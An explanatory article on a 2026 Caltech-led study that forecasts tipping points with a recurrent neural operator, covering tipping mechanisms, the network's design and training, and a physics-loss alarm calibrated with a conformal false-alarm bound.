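# Forecasting tipping points with a recurrent neural operator: the Caltech-led study of 2026

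## What did the Caltech-led team report, and what is a tipping point?

On 15 October 2026 the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) announced a machine-learning method for forecasting tipping points. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change in conditions makes a system's behaviour shift abruptly, often in a way that is hard to reverse. Climate scientists use the term for the possible collapse of ice sheets or of the ocean's overturning circulation. A wing reaches a similar threshold when it tilts too steeply into the oncoming air and loses lift. Caltech's announcement, *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (2026), presents the work as a step towards models that can predict "irreversible shifts in climate and other systems".

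The research appeared the same day in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In *Tipping point forecasting in nonstationary dynamics on function spaces*, Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent neural operator (RNO), a neural network that keeps a running memory of a system's past, on how the system behaves before it tips. They then run the network forward in time and raise an alarm when the future it predicts starts to violate a known physical law, such as the conservation of mass. The main test used a simple model of low cloud under rising carbon dioxide. Forecasting 2.45 years ahead, the method predicted the loss of the cloud to within 0.03 years, or about 11 days, of when it happened in the simulation. A second set of tests used airflow over a simulated wing.

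All of this evidence comes from computer simulations. The paper calls the cloud model "a real-world system" in one place and "an idealization of the physical climate system" in another. Only the second description is accurate, and the 11-day figure is not a forecast for the Earth's actual clouds.

Four of the seven researchers work at Caltech: Miguel Liu-Schiaffini, Sze Chai Leung, Hyunji Jane Bae and Anima Anandkumar. Clare Singer is at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Nikola Kovachki and Kamyar Azizzadenesheli are at the chip company NVIDIA. Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues released a first preprint, *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, on 17 August 2023, more than three years before the paper reached the journal. It included the network, the alarm, the cloud model and two textbook systems of chaotic equations, but not the wing. Its six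 authors included Tapio Schneider of Caltech, who had developed the cloud model with Singer.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues posted revised versions on 6 and 14 January 2026. By then Leung and Bae had joined as authors, Schneider was no longer listed, and the paper included the wing experiments. In the January text the team still presented their work as "the first tipping point forecasting framework" of its scope and called its statistical procedure novel, but they dropped both claims from the PNAS version.

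### Drift and chaos

A system is stationary when the conditions that govern it stay fixed. Its averages, its range and the timing of its fluctuations are then the same from one long period to the next, so a good record of its past also describes its future, at least statistically. In a non-stationary system the governing conditions drift, and past statistics no longer describe its future. The drifting outside influence is called the forcing. For the clouds it is the carbon dioxide level, and for the wing it is the angle to the air.

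In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny difference in the starting state grows until two runs that began almost alike no longer resemble each other. A chaotic system can still be stationary. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next year, but if the climate held still, the average for that month would be easy to estimate from old records.

Forecasting is hard here because chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the system's exact state, and drift makes past averages, the usual fallback, unreliable. Modellers could in principle find a tipping point by solving the governing equations numerically over a long enough period. But Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues point out that this takes so much computing that modellers often lower the resolution or simulate only part of the domain, and so lose accuracy or generality.

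### One equation that tips

The smallest useful example has a single variable, x, and a single forcing, p:

dx/dt = p + x − x³

The left side is the rate at which x changes. The system's equilibria are the values of x at which the right side equals zero, so that x stays constant. With p = 0, these are −1, 0 and 1. After a small nudge away from −1 or 1, x returns to where it was, but after a nudge away from 0 it moves towards one of the other two. The system therefore has two stable states separated by an unstable one, like two valleys in which a ball can rest, with a ridge between them. *Mean-field theory for double-well systems on degree-heterogeneous networks* (2022) notes that modellers have used equations of this type for ecosystems, ice sheets and the ocean's thermohaline circulation.

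Now put the system in its lower state and raise p slowly. The equilibria move as follows.

| Forcing p | Lower stable state | Unstable divide | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | none | none |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | none | none | 1.16 |

As p increases from 0 to 0.38, the lower state rises by only 0.37, from −1 to −0.63, while the divide falls toward it. Slightly above 0.38, the two merge and vanish, and x climbs to the upper state. Increasing p by another 0.01 is therefore enough to move the resting state by about 1.8.

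At an equilibrium, p = x³ − x. The lower state disappears at the peak of this curve, where the slope, 3x² − 1, is zero. The peak is at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577, so the threshold is p = √(4/27), or about 0.385. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) gives the same value, with plus and minus √(4/27) as the limits of the range in which both stable states exist. A bifurcation is a value of the forcing at which the number or stability of a system's equilibria changes. When a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge, it is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

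The threshold of 0.385 depends on the equation's constants. *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020) gives the general formula as √(4b³/27a), where a is the constant on the cubic term and b is the constant on the linear term. Someone who knew the general form of the equation but not its constants would know that a threshold existed but not where it was.

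If p comes back down to 0.38, the upper state still exists, so x stays there. At p = 0, where the experiment began, x now rests at 1 instead of −1. The upper state vanishes only when p falls below about −0.385, and x then drops to about −1.15. This behavior, in which conditions have to go back well past the original threshold before the old state returns, is called hysteresis. Between the two thresholds, the system's state depends on its history as well as the current value of p.

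In this equation, a small disturbance near the lower state dies away at a rate of 3x² − 1. The rate falls from 2 when p = 0 to 0.19 when p = 0.38, so the system takes about ten times as long to settle. Forecasters have long tried to exploit this slowing, and traditional early warning signals are statistical traces of it.

### Noise and speed

A slow ramp through a bifurcation is only one way to tip. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, consider any system whose input changes with time. If somebody froze the input at its present value, the system would settle into some stable behaviour, which they call the quasi-static attractor. They distinguish three causes of tipping by what happens to it:

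- In bifurcation tipping, the attractor itself loses its stability or disappears, as the lower state does at p = 0.385.
- In noise-induced tipping, the attractor is still there, but random fluctuations knock the system away from it.
- In rate-dependent tipping, the attractor is still there too, but it moves faster than the system can follow.

In the cubic equation, noise can tip the system well before the bifurcation. When p = 0, a random push has to move x a full unit to cross the divide between the two states. When p = 0.3, the distance is only about 0.45. The forcing is still below the threshold of 0.385, so without noise the system would stay in its lower state, but a push of half a unit, too small to tip it at p = 0, is now enough. Noise can also tip a system whose forcing isn't drifting. Ashwin and colleagues cite a study of a simple energy-balance model of the globe in which random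 disturbances alone flip the climate between a warm and a cold state, with a characteristic time of 100,000 years.

Rate-dependent tipping is harder to picture, and a second equation from the same paper helps:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here μ is a fixed positive number and the input λ grows at a steady speed r. For any frozen λ, there is a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one 2√μ above it. Both exist for every λ, so changing λ never causes a bifurcation. But the stable state moves down at speed r, and x lags behind it. Writing y for x + λ turns the equation into dy/dt = y² − μ + r, which has a stable resting value only while r is smaller than μ. Below that speed, x settles at a constant distance behind the stable state. Above it, x falls too far behind, passes the unstable state and grows without limit. With μ = 1, a system that starts in its stable state does not tip at r = 0.9 but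 does at r = 1.1, although λ passes through the same values in both cases.

Real systems can combine all of these mechanisms. A forecaster who looks only for a critical level of the forcing will miss some tipping events. This is one attraction of a method that uses the system's behaviour and doesn't require the forecaster to identify the mechanism first.

In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) complain that researchers use "tipping point" both for a threshold and for the visible transition in the data. The transition can come long after the threshold is crossed. If p in the cubic equation rises by 0.01 per unit of time, the lower state vanishes at p = 0.385, but x does not cross zero until p reaches about 0.47. If p turns back soon enough after passing the threshold, the transition never happens.

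Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues place the tipping point at the first time in the forecast when the violation of physics crosses a preset limit. This gives a date for the event under one particular course of the forcing. The date doesn't establish a safe level of carbon dioxide, because the same event could occur at a different level if carbon dioxide rose faster or slower.

### Abrupt, irreversible, or both

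The shift in the cubic equation is both abrupt and hard to undo. A system can have either property without the other, although popular accounts tend to treat them as one. An ice sheet may take many centuries to disappear after it passes its threshold and still be very hard to restore. A system with only one stable state can respond very steeply to its forcing within a narrow range, then go back along the same path when the forcing returns to its earlier level.

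Current definitions allow for such cases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose wording Börner and Dijkstra quote, says that a system reorganises "often abruptly and/or irreversibly" beyond a critical threshold. Börner and Dijkstra go further and argue that neither attribute is necessary or sufficient for tipping. An abrupt change may only reflect an abrupt change in the forcing, or it may be a temporary extreme event. Irreversibility is hard to test because someone has to reverse the forcing, and the result can still mislead. A linear system cannot tip, but if it has inertia it lags behind a quick reversal, and the lag looks like hysteresis. By their own definition, a system tips when a feedback that amplifies itself drives it through a lasting, nonlinear change, and this includes changes that can be reversed.

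Caltech's phrase "irreversible shifts" is therefore too strong for what the team tested. The PNAS paper's wording, "abrupt and often irreversible", is more careful. The cloud model comes closest to being irreversible because it has hysteresis, so the cloud does not return as soon as carbon dioxide falls below the level at which it broke up. Hysteresis makes a return harder but does not rule it out. In the cubic equation, for example, a p below −0.385 restores the old state completely.

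Stall is a poor fit for the term "tipping point" because a pilot can reverse it by lowering the nose, which restores lift. It may also be less abrupt than the term suggests in the team's wing simulations. These ran at Reynolds numbers of 1,000 and 5,000, far below the values for an airliner. The Reynolds number measures how strong a fluid's inertia is relative to its viscosity, and Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues note that the loss of lift at stall tends to be more gradual when this number is low.

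None of this weakens the forecasts, because the alarm responds only to a change in behaviour. But for the same reason, even a correct alarm does not show whether the change can be undone. Finding that out requires something else, such as a physical model of the system or an experiment that reverses the forcing.

### A record with no tipping event in it

A network cannot learn to forecast climate tipping points from past examples of them, because the roughly forty years of detailed historical data that Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues refer to contain no tipping event.

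Suppose a network is trained on the cubic equation using only runs that start in the lower state with p at 0 and end before p reaches 0.385. In these runs, x stays between −1 and about −0.58. Many formulas fit that range equally well but differ outside it, and nothing in the data favours the one with a second stable state near 1.15. More runs of the same kind would improve the network's model of the lower state but add little information about the upper one. Drift adds to the problem even before the threshold, because the network has to apply what it learned at one level of forcing to a level missing from its training data. Machine-learning researchers call such a mismatch between training data and later data a distribution shift.

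Weather forecasters face a similar problem. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that artificial intelligence has difficulty predicting events unlike any in its training data.

The Caltech-led team bases its alarm on this weakness. A network that has learned only the behaviour before tipping should go wrong beyond the threshold, even if it learned that behaviour perfectly. Earlier researchers had noticed that prediction errors grow at a tipping point, but measuring an error directly requires the true outcome, which is available only after the system has tipped. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues instead check the forecast against a physical law, the conservation of mass. The real system must obey this law, so a forecast that violates it is wrong, and anyone can check this as soon as the forecast is made.

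A forecast that breaks the physical law is certainly wrong, but the error may come from a poor network while the system is far from any threshold. Wrong forecasts can also obey the law, particularly when it covers only part of the physics. The alarm is informative only if the network tracks the drifting system closely enough before the threshold that its failure beyond it stands out from its ordinary errors.

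## How does the recurrent neural operator learn a system that keeps changing?

The Caltech-led team combined two older designs to follow a drifting system up to its threshold. The first is the neural operator, which works on whole functions, such as the air's velocity at every point around a wing. The second is a gated memory that researchers first built for machine translation.

### From grid points to functions

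An ordinary neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Suppose it has to predict the temperature along a metal rod from readings at 100 evenly spaced points. In the simplest kind of layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so predicting 100 values takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights. With 200 points the layer would need 40,000 weights, and the old ones couldn't be reused because each belonged to a particular pair of points.

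A neural operator treats the temperature as a function v(x), with a value at every position x, and replaces the weighted sum with an integral:

(Kv)(x) = ∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy

The kernel κ(x, y) sets how strongly the value at y influences the output at x. Training adjusts the kernel rather than a table of weights. A computer approximates the integral by a sum over the available points, and a finer grid makes that sum more accurate without changing the kernel or its parameters.

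The idea behind neural operators comes from the mathematics of differential equations. Anandkumar (2026) explains in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* that the solution of a linear equation is an integral with a fixed kernel, its Green's function. A neural operator handles nonlinear equations by stacking several learned integrals, with a nonlinear function after each. Anandkumar, who led the team that invented neural operators, compares them to vector graphics, which stay sharp at any magnification, and compares ordinary networks to images with a fixed number of pixels.

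### The Fourier layer

Computing the integral directly is slow, because every output point depends on every input point. Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, describe the usual shortcut. If the kernel depends only on the difference x − y, the integral is a convolution, and a Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves, turns convolution into multiplication. A Fourier layer therefore works as follows:

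1. Transform the input function into waves of different frequencies.
2. Keep a limited number of the lowest frequencies and drop the rest.
3. Multiply what remains by learned weights.
4. Transform the result back into a function of position.

The layer also applies a learned linear operation separately at each point, adds the two results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. These operations restore some of the fine detail lost in the second step.

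The weights belong to frequencies, so the grid has no effect on how many there are. A wave that completes three cycles along the rod is the same wave whether 100 or 1,000 sensors record it. Koren and Lanthaler (2025), in *Merging Memory and Space*, give the parameter count of a Fourier neural operator as proportional to

L · H² · mᵈ

where L is the number of layers, m is the number of frequencies kept in each dimension and d is the number of dimensions. H is the width, meaning the number of values that the network carries at each point. A small "lifting" network expands the raw input to this width at the start, and a "projection" network reduces it again at the end. In one of the team's smaller networks, H was 48 and m was 24 in a single dimension, time. Each Fourier layer then has about 48² × 24, or 55,000, frequency weights, and sampling the data ten times as finely would leave that number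 unchanged.

A fixed parameter count guarantees that the network will run on a finer grid, but its output there may be inaccurate. In *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, Subedi and Tewari (2026) proved that accurate fine-grid output can be impossible to learn from coarse-grid training, even for a simple linear operator whose inputs are known everywhere. They also proved that it is possible when the output functions are smooth enough. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2025) concluded that learned operators cannot predict accurately at resolutions other than the one used in training. Duruisseaux and colleagues attribute the stripes in those results to a software fault and report that corrected code and better settings remove them, although some errors in the finest detail remain.

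This dispute hardly affects the tipping-point forecasts, because those experiments didn't require a network to change resolution. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues sampled the training and test data for the chaotic equations at the same spacing, and they trained and evaluated the networks for the wing on the same region of the same grid. The experiments did need a network that could handle large fields efficiently.

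### Why a drifting system calls for memory

In the earlier cubic equation, dx/dt = p + x − x³, a network that receives x but not the forcing p can't determine p from a single reading of x = −0.8. The system could be at rest there with p = 0.288, or returning to −1 after a disturbance with p = 0. A short stretch of data distinguishes the two cases, because x holds steady if p is 0.288 and falls if p is 0. Estimating how fast p is rising is harder. If p drifts slowly, it barely changes within a short stretch, so the network needs data from further back.

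In the cloud experiments, the network receives the cloud model's five state variables but not the carbon dioxide level. It therefore has to get any information about the drift from how the clouds, the air and the sea surface have been changing.

Buitrago Ruiz, Marwah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Memory for Modeling Time-Dependent PDEs*, give a more general reason for using memory. According to the Mori–Zwanzig theory from statistical physics, the exact equation for the observed part of a system includes a term that adds up that part's past, which makes up for some of what the observer can't measure now. The researchers tested this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic patterns. Adding memory to a Fourier-type operator cut its error by a factor of up to six with data at only 32 points, but brought no improvement with 128.

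Size alone does not explain the advantage on coarse data, because in one of the 32-point tests a memoryless network with eight times as many parameters still had about three times the error. These experiments used equations that didn't drift, so they are only indirect evidence for the tipping-point work. But an unmeasured forcing is missing information, like the detail lost in coarse data, so the same reasoning applies.

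### The gates

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues divide time into equal intervals. Let u be the system's state over the current interval, as a function of position and time, and let h be the hidden state, a function of the same kind that holds the network's memory. For each interval, one cell of the RNO computes four things:

- Reset gate: r = σ(A₁u + B₁h + b₁)
- Update gate: z = σ(A₂u + B₂h + b₂)
- Candidate state: ĥ = φ(A₃u + B₃(r·h) + b₃)
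- New hidden state: h′ = (1 − z)·h + z·ĥ

The A's and B's are six Fourier layers, each with its own weights. The b's are learned functions that shift the results up or down. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The function φ, a scaled exponential linear unit, multiplies positive numbers by a constant and levels off for large negative ones. A dot means multiplication point by point. The RNO is modeled on the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network from 2014 whose memory is a list of numbers. The RNO replaces the GRU's weight matrices with Fourier layers and the list of numbers with a function.

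The update gate, z, controls how much of the memory the cell replaces. If the hidden state at some point is 2 and the candidate is 5, then z = 0.1 gives a new value of 2.3 and z = 0.9 gives 4.7. If z stays at 0.1, about 35% of an old value survives ten intervals, which is long enough to carry information about a slow drift. At 0.9, only 1% survives two intervals, so the memory follows fast fluctuations.

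The reset gate, r, controls how much the old memory contributes to the candidate. The candidate combines old memory with new data where r is near 1, but depends almost entirely on the current interval where r is near 0, which is useful if conditions have changed so much that earlier behaviour is a poor guide. Both gates are functions, so their settings can differ from place to place and between the network's channels. These settings are determined by the current input and the network's weights, which are learned from the training data.

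The full network stacks three to five of these cells between the lifting and projection networks. Each cell keeps its new hidden state as memory for the next interval and also passes it to the cell above. The projection network turns the top cell's output into a prediction of the system's next interval.

### Warm-up and rollout

At the start of a run, the hidden state is a learned default that contains no information about that run. The team found that this tends to make the first few predictions poor, so they begin with a warm-up phase. They feed the network true data for several intervals and discard its predictions, keeping only the hidden state that builds up. In the prediction phase, the network's output for one interval replaces the true data as input for the next, and the hidden state keeps updating. A long forecast made this way is called a rollout.

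For the clouds, an interval is 128 days. The warm-up uses five intervals, or about 1.75 years of true data, and the rollout then covers seven intervals, or 2.45 years. The wing experiments used a warm-up of four intervals. The team reports that three to ten warm-up intervals work well for most systems and that the exact number often makes little difference.

### Why training on one step is not enough

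The obvious way to train such a network is to penalise its errors in predicting the next interval from true data. During a rollout, however, its inputs are its own slightly wrong predictions, which differ from anything in its training. Its errors on these inputs can be larger, and they carry over into the next input.

The team therefore runs the network on its own output during training as well, for M steps, and penalises the error at each:

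loss = Σ λₙ ‖uₙ − ûₙ‖, for n = 1 to M

Here uₙ is the true state n intervals ahead, ûₙ is the prediction, and the double bars denote the overall size of the difference. The team set λₙ, the weight given to step n, to 1 throughout. M was 3 for the wing, 5 for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, 10 for the clouds and 12 for the Lorenz system, a set of three chaotic equations used as a toy model of the atmosphere.

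The effect is clearest in a test with the team's recurrent neural network (RNN), a comparison network without Fourier layers. The team trained versions of it on the Lorenz system with M set to 1, 8 and 12. The errors below are relative, meaning the size of the error divided by the size of the true signal.

| Steps ahead | RNN-1 | RNN-8 | RNN-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.014 | 0.059 |
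| 8 | 0.355 | 0.015 | 0.062 |
| 16 | 0.403 | 0.033 | 0.081 |
| 64 | 0.406 | 0.237 | 0.223 |
| 128 | 0.401 | 0.343 | 0.305 |

RNN-1 is the most accurate of the three at one step, but its error grows fourteenfold at the second. RNN-8 is slightly less accurate at the first step, but its error stays almost level through the eighth. RNN-12, which trains on more steps, is clearly worse than RNN-8 up to 16 steps, which the team attributes to training that settled on a poor solution. But RNN-12 is slightly better at 64 and 128 steps, so the best M depends on how far ahead the forecast must go.

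Ye, Zhang and Wang (2025) analysed the same mismatch mathematically in *Recurrent Neural Operators*. For a network trained on single steps, their upper bound on the rollout error grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, T. The bound multiplies the error per step by (eᶜᵀ − 1)/C, where C measures how strongly the network amplifies differences in its input. For a network trained on its own output, the multiplier is T. With C = 1 and T = 5, the multipliers are about 147 and 5. Both bounds describe worst cases, and the linear one assumes that training has made the network stable. No training method can remove the error growth that comes from chaos itself.

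Weather models are trained in a similar way. Anandkumar says FourCastNet, a global weather model built on neural operators, is trained mainly to predict one step of about six hours, with some further training over a few steps.

### The comparison networks

The Fourier neural operator dates from 2020. In 2022 a group that included four of the tipping-point paper's authors introduced the Markov neural operator (MNO) for chaotic systems that do not drift. "Markov" means that the present state alone determines what comes next, so the original MNO uses only the state at one instant to predict the state a short time later.

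Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues modified the MNO for their comparison. Their version takes a whole time interval as input and predicts the next whole interval, as the RNO does. This gives it a short memory, 128 days in the cloud experiments, but it carries nothing over from earlier intervals. The change makes it a stronger baseline than the original MNO would have been, and the comparison is between a model with a short memory and one with a longer memory.

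The RNN baseline, a GRU, has a running memory, but that memory is a fixed-length list of numbers, and the input has to be on a fixed grid. For the clouds, five variables recorded daily for 128 days make 640 input numbers, and a longer interval requires a larger network. The wing's velocity field is much larger, with two components at each of about 57,000 grid points, while the RNN's hidden state has 64 dimensions. The RNN also needed a longer warm-up on the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky systems, ten intervals instead of five.

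The team tuned each network separately and didn't match their sizes. This is a reasonable way to find the best version of each, but the RNO has more weights than the MNO, and that could explain part of any lead it has.

Other groups have built operators with memory since the RNO's first preprint in 2023. Buitrago Ruiz and colleagues presented the Memory Neural Operator at a conference in 2025. Ye and colleagues also use the name "Recurrent Neural Operator", but their networks have no gates or hidden state, and "recurrent" refers only to training on the network's own output. Koren and Lanthaler introduced the State Space Neural Operator, which replaces the Fourier layer's fixed frequencies with learned ones. On simulated fluids with a forcing that changed over time, its relative error was 0.026, compared with 0.044 for a Fourier neural operator that also had a memory module and about 180 times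 as many parameters.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues cite all three but compare the RNO only with the MNO and the RNN. Whether the RNO's gates work better than the newer kinds of memory remains untested.

### What it costs to run

Each RNO cell contains six Fourier layers, while an MNO layer has one, so the RNO uses much more memory. It is also slower, partly because it processes the warm-up one interval at a time. The team measured both networks on a single NVIDIA P100, a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and timed how long each took to generate one complete run.

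| System | RNO memory | MNO memory | RNO time | MNO time | Numerical solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 8.1 MB | 1.9 MB | 30.8 s | 11.1 s | about 90 s |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | about 90 MB | about 7 MB | 1.3 s | 0.3 s | about 19 s |
| Clouds | 254 MB | 10 MB | 1.07 s | 0.22 s | about 100 s |

The cloud figures are for the best-performing version of each network. An MNO with the same width and number of frequencies as the RNO would take up 34 MB.

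The RNO is about 3 times as fast as the solver on the Lorenz system, 15 times on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and 94 times on the clouds. All three speedups are below the range that Duruisseaux and colleagues call typical for neural operators, 100 to 1,000,000 times, but these are small systems that a solver already handles easily. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to produce the data and train the network. At 100 seconds each, the team's 150 cloud runs would take the solver about four hours, so the network saves time only if someone needs many forecasts.

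The team estimates that simple dynamics need on the order of 1,000 training pairs and complex dynamics on the order of 10,000. Each pair is one stretch of data and the stretch that follows it. They call this a very coarse estimate from their own experiments, which may not hold for other systems. The team trained the cloud network on 45 simulated runs of up to 20 years each, enough for about 2,500 pairs if the runs are cut into 128-day intervals that do not overlap. A single 40-year record cut the same way would provide just over 110 pairs.

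## How does the method turn a prediction that breaks physics into a dated warning?

In *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics* (2022), Patel and Ott trained a network on simulated systems before they tipped, then compared its forecasts with what the systems did next. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues credit this work with the observation that a network trained well on the earlier behaviour makes a significant error when the system tips. They built their alarm on this observation, since it means a large error can be a sign of tipping.

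Patel and Ott's headline result was instead that the network could often predict the tipping itself. In one experiment the Lorenz system moved in a regular cycle during training and later became chaotic. The network's forecasts also became chaotic, but they were still cycling at time 60, when the simulated runs had already tipped. By time 80 both were chaotic. The error spiked around time 60 and then fell. In another experiment the forcing drifted much less during training, and the network missed the transition altogether. The simulated system became chaotic near time 200, but the forecasts were still cycling at time 300. In both experiments the error grew at the tipping point, and the alarm relies only on this growth.

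Patel and Ott could measure the error because they had simulated the future as well as the past. The Caltech-led team needed a way to detect error from the forecast alone.

### The physics loss

They chose the physics loss, a number that measures how badly a predicted state violates a known physical law. Many laws give the rate at which something changes. To check a forecast against such a law, one works out the rate twice, once from the slope of the predicted curve and once by putting the predicted state into the equation. The physics loss is the size of the difference. For the cubic equation used earlier to illustrate tipping, it is

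physics loss = | slope of predicted x − (p + x − x³) |

Suppose a network has been given data only from x's lower state, and it predicts that x will stay at −0.58 while p rises slowly through the threshold of 0.385. The slope of this forecast is zero. At p = 0.38 the bracket is −0.005, so the loss is tiny. The loss rises to 0.015 at p = 0.40 and 0.115 at p = 0.50, because the forecast still holds x constant above the threshold, where the equation has no equilibrium near −0.58.

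Only the network's predictions break physics at a tipping point; the system itself still follows physical laws. In Quanta Magazine's *Chaos Researchers Can Now Predict Perilous Points of No Return*, Ott described the future of a drifting system as "evolving by different rules". But in the cubic equation, the same formula governs x at p = 0.3 and at p = 0.5, and only the value of p differs. A network that predicted the future exactly would have a physics loss of zero before, during and after the transition.

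A network that could extrapolate accurately past the threshold would therefore set off no alarm, but the forecaster could see the shift in the forecast itself. Patel and Ott suspect that extrapolation from pre-tipping data alone will usually work only for transitions without hysteresis. If they are right, the alarm is most useful for transitions with hysteresis, which are hard to undo.

The alarm also requires that the network's predictions be able to violate the physical law. The team trained the RNO only to match data, without the physics loss. If they had built conservation of mass into the network, every prediction would have satisfied that law automatically, and checking it could never have triggered the alarm.

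The cubic formula contains p, so computing the loss requires knowing the forcing at the predicted time. The same is true of the laws the team used for the clouds and the two chaotic systems. The check therefore needs the carbon dioxide level, even though the network never receives it. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the whole course of the forcing, but anyone applying the method to the real atmosphere would have to assume a path for future emissions.

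### From a forecast to a date

The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the RNO on runs that end before the system tips.
2. Choose the forecast horizon, T, which is how far ahead each rollout will look.
3. Make forecasts of that length on the calibration set, a group of pre-tipping runs kept out of training, and record their physics losses. Use these to set a threshold for what counts as abnormal.
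4. For a new run, warm up the network on true data up to the present and roll it forward by T.
5. Compute the physics loss of the predicted state and compare it with the threshold.
6. If the loss is below the threshold, wait for more data and repeat steps 4 and 5. The first predicted time at which the loss exceeds the threshold is the date of the tipping point.

Every warning has two times, the time it is made and the later time it gives for the event. In the cloud test these were 2.45 years apart because the team wanted a horizon much longer than a single interval and set T to seven intervals. They set T to ten intervals for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the wing, and to 200 for the Lorenz system. The team therefore chose the 2.45 years in advance, and the method succeeded at that setting, but they did not measure the 2.45 years as a limit on how far ahead it can warn.

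Changing T requires repeating the calibration because errors accumulate during a rollout. A physics loss that would be unusually high after one interval may be normal after seven.

The date also depends on the threshold. In the cubic example, a threshold of 0.015 puts the event at p = 0.40 and a threshold of 0.115 puts it at p = 0.50. If p rises by 0.01 per unit of time, those dates are ten units apart. The choice of threshold matters much less when the loss jumps abruptly, because it then crosses low and high thresholds at almost the same time.

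### How high is abnormal?

The trained network makes some errors, so the physics loss is above zero even when the system is far from tipping. If the threshold were too low, these ordinary errors would trigger alarms. The team therefore first choose a false-alarm level, α, which is the largest probability they will accept that an ordinary pre-tipping forecast triggers the alarm, and then set the threshold to match. Their procedure is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a model's errors on held-out data to determine how far to trust its later predictions.

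Let n be the number of physics losses recorded in calibration. For any value p (here a loss, no longer the forcing), let F̂(p) be the share of those losses that are no larger than p. If 930 of 1,000 losses are no larger than 0.2, then F̂(0.2) = 0.93. Let F(p) be the true probability that a pre-tipping forecast has a loss no larger than p. F is unknown, and F̂ estimates it from a finite sample.

With α = 0.07, the obvious threshold would be the 930th smallest loss, since only 7% of the calibration losses lie above it. But a lucky calibration set might contain unusually few large losses, and the true false-alarm rate would then be higher than 7%. To guard against this, the team use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a result from 1956 that Pascal Massart sharpened in 1990. It limits the largest gap between the two curves:

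probability that the gap exceeds ε anywhere ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Let δ be the risk one will accept that the calibration set is this misleading. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Subtracting the margin ε from F̂ gives a conservative curve, L(p) = max(F̂(p) − ε, 0). The threshold, l(α), is the smallest loss at which L reaches 1 − α, or equivalently, at which F̂ reaches 1 − α + ε.

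With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, ε = √(ln(2,000)/2,000) ≈ 0.0616. If α = 0.07, F̂ must reach 1 − 0.07 + 0.0616, or about 0.9916, so the threshold is the 992nd smallest loss instead of the 930th. Only eight of the 1,000 calibration losses lie above it, although the nominal false-alarm level is 7%.

This also shows why α cannot be smaller than ε. If it were, F̂ would have to exceed 1, and no share of a sample can be larger than the whole. At α = ε, F̂ has to equal 1 exactly, so the threshold is the largest loss in the calibration set and a single freak forecast can determine it. The smallest available α depends on how many losses there are:

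| Calibration losses, n | Smallest α with δ = 0.05 | Smallest α with δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.195 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Halving the smallest α takes four times as many losses. A stricter δ has less effect, since cutting it fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, raises the margin by less than half. For the Lorenz system, the team used the smallest α they could, about 0.03, which corresponds to roughly 4,000 losses with δ = 0.001. An α of 0.01 would take about 38,000. This need for data helps to explain why they kept 100 of their 150 cloud runs for calibration.

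### Why the false-alarm rate stays below α

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an alarm that goes off above l(α) has a false-positive rate of at most α.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set is a fair one, meaning that F̂ is within ε of F everywhere.
2. In that case F is never below F̂ − ε, so it is never below the cautious curve L.
3. At the threshold, L is at least 1 − α by construction. F is therefore at least 1 − α there too.
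4. A false alarm is a pre-tipping forecast whose loss lies above the threshold. Its probability is 1 − F(l(α)), which is at most α.

The probability δ is the chance that the calibration set produces a misleading threshold, which would make every later alarm unreliable. If the calibration is sound, α is the upper limit on the chance that an ordinary forecast raises the alarm. In the worked example, there is a 99.9% chance that the threshold lets no more than 7% of ordinary forecasts raise the alarm.

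In the proof in a revised version of the preprint, the probability that the loss exceeds l(α) is wrongly described as "lower bounded" by the probability that it exceeds the true 1 − α level of F. A lower bound would not limit how often false alarms occur. The correct term is "upper bounded", because l(α) is at least as high as the true level, so any loss that exceeds l(α) also exceeds the true level. The proposition holds with this correction.

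The inequality covers the whole curve, so the guarantee holds for every α at once. A forecaster can calibrate once and then compare the alarms at 7%, 10% and 20% without weakening the guarantee. The team prefer this to quantile regression, which estimates individual levels of the distribution directly, because such levels cannot in general be estimated reliably from a finite sample.

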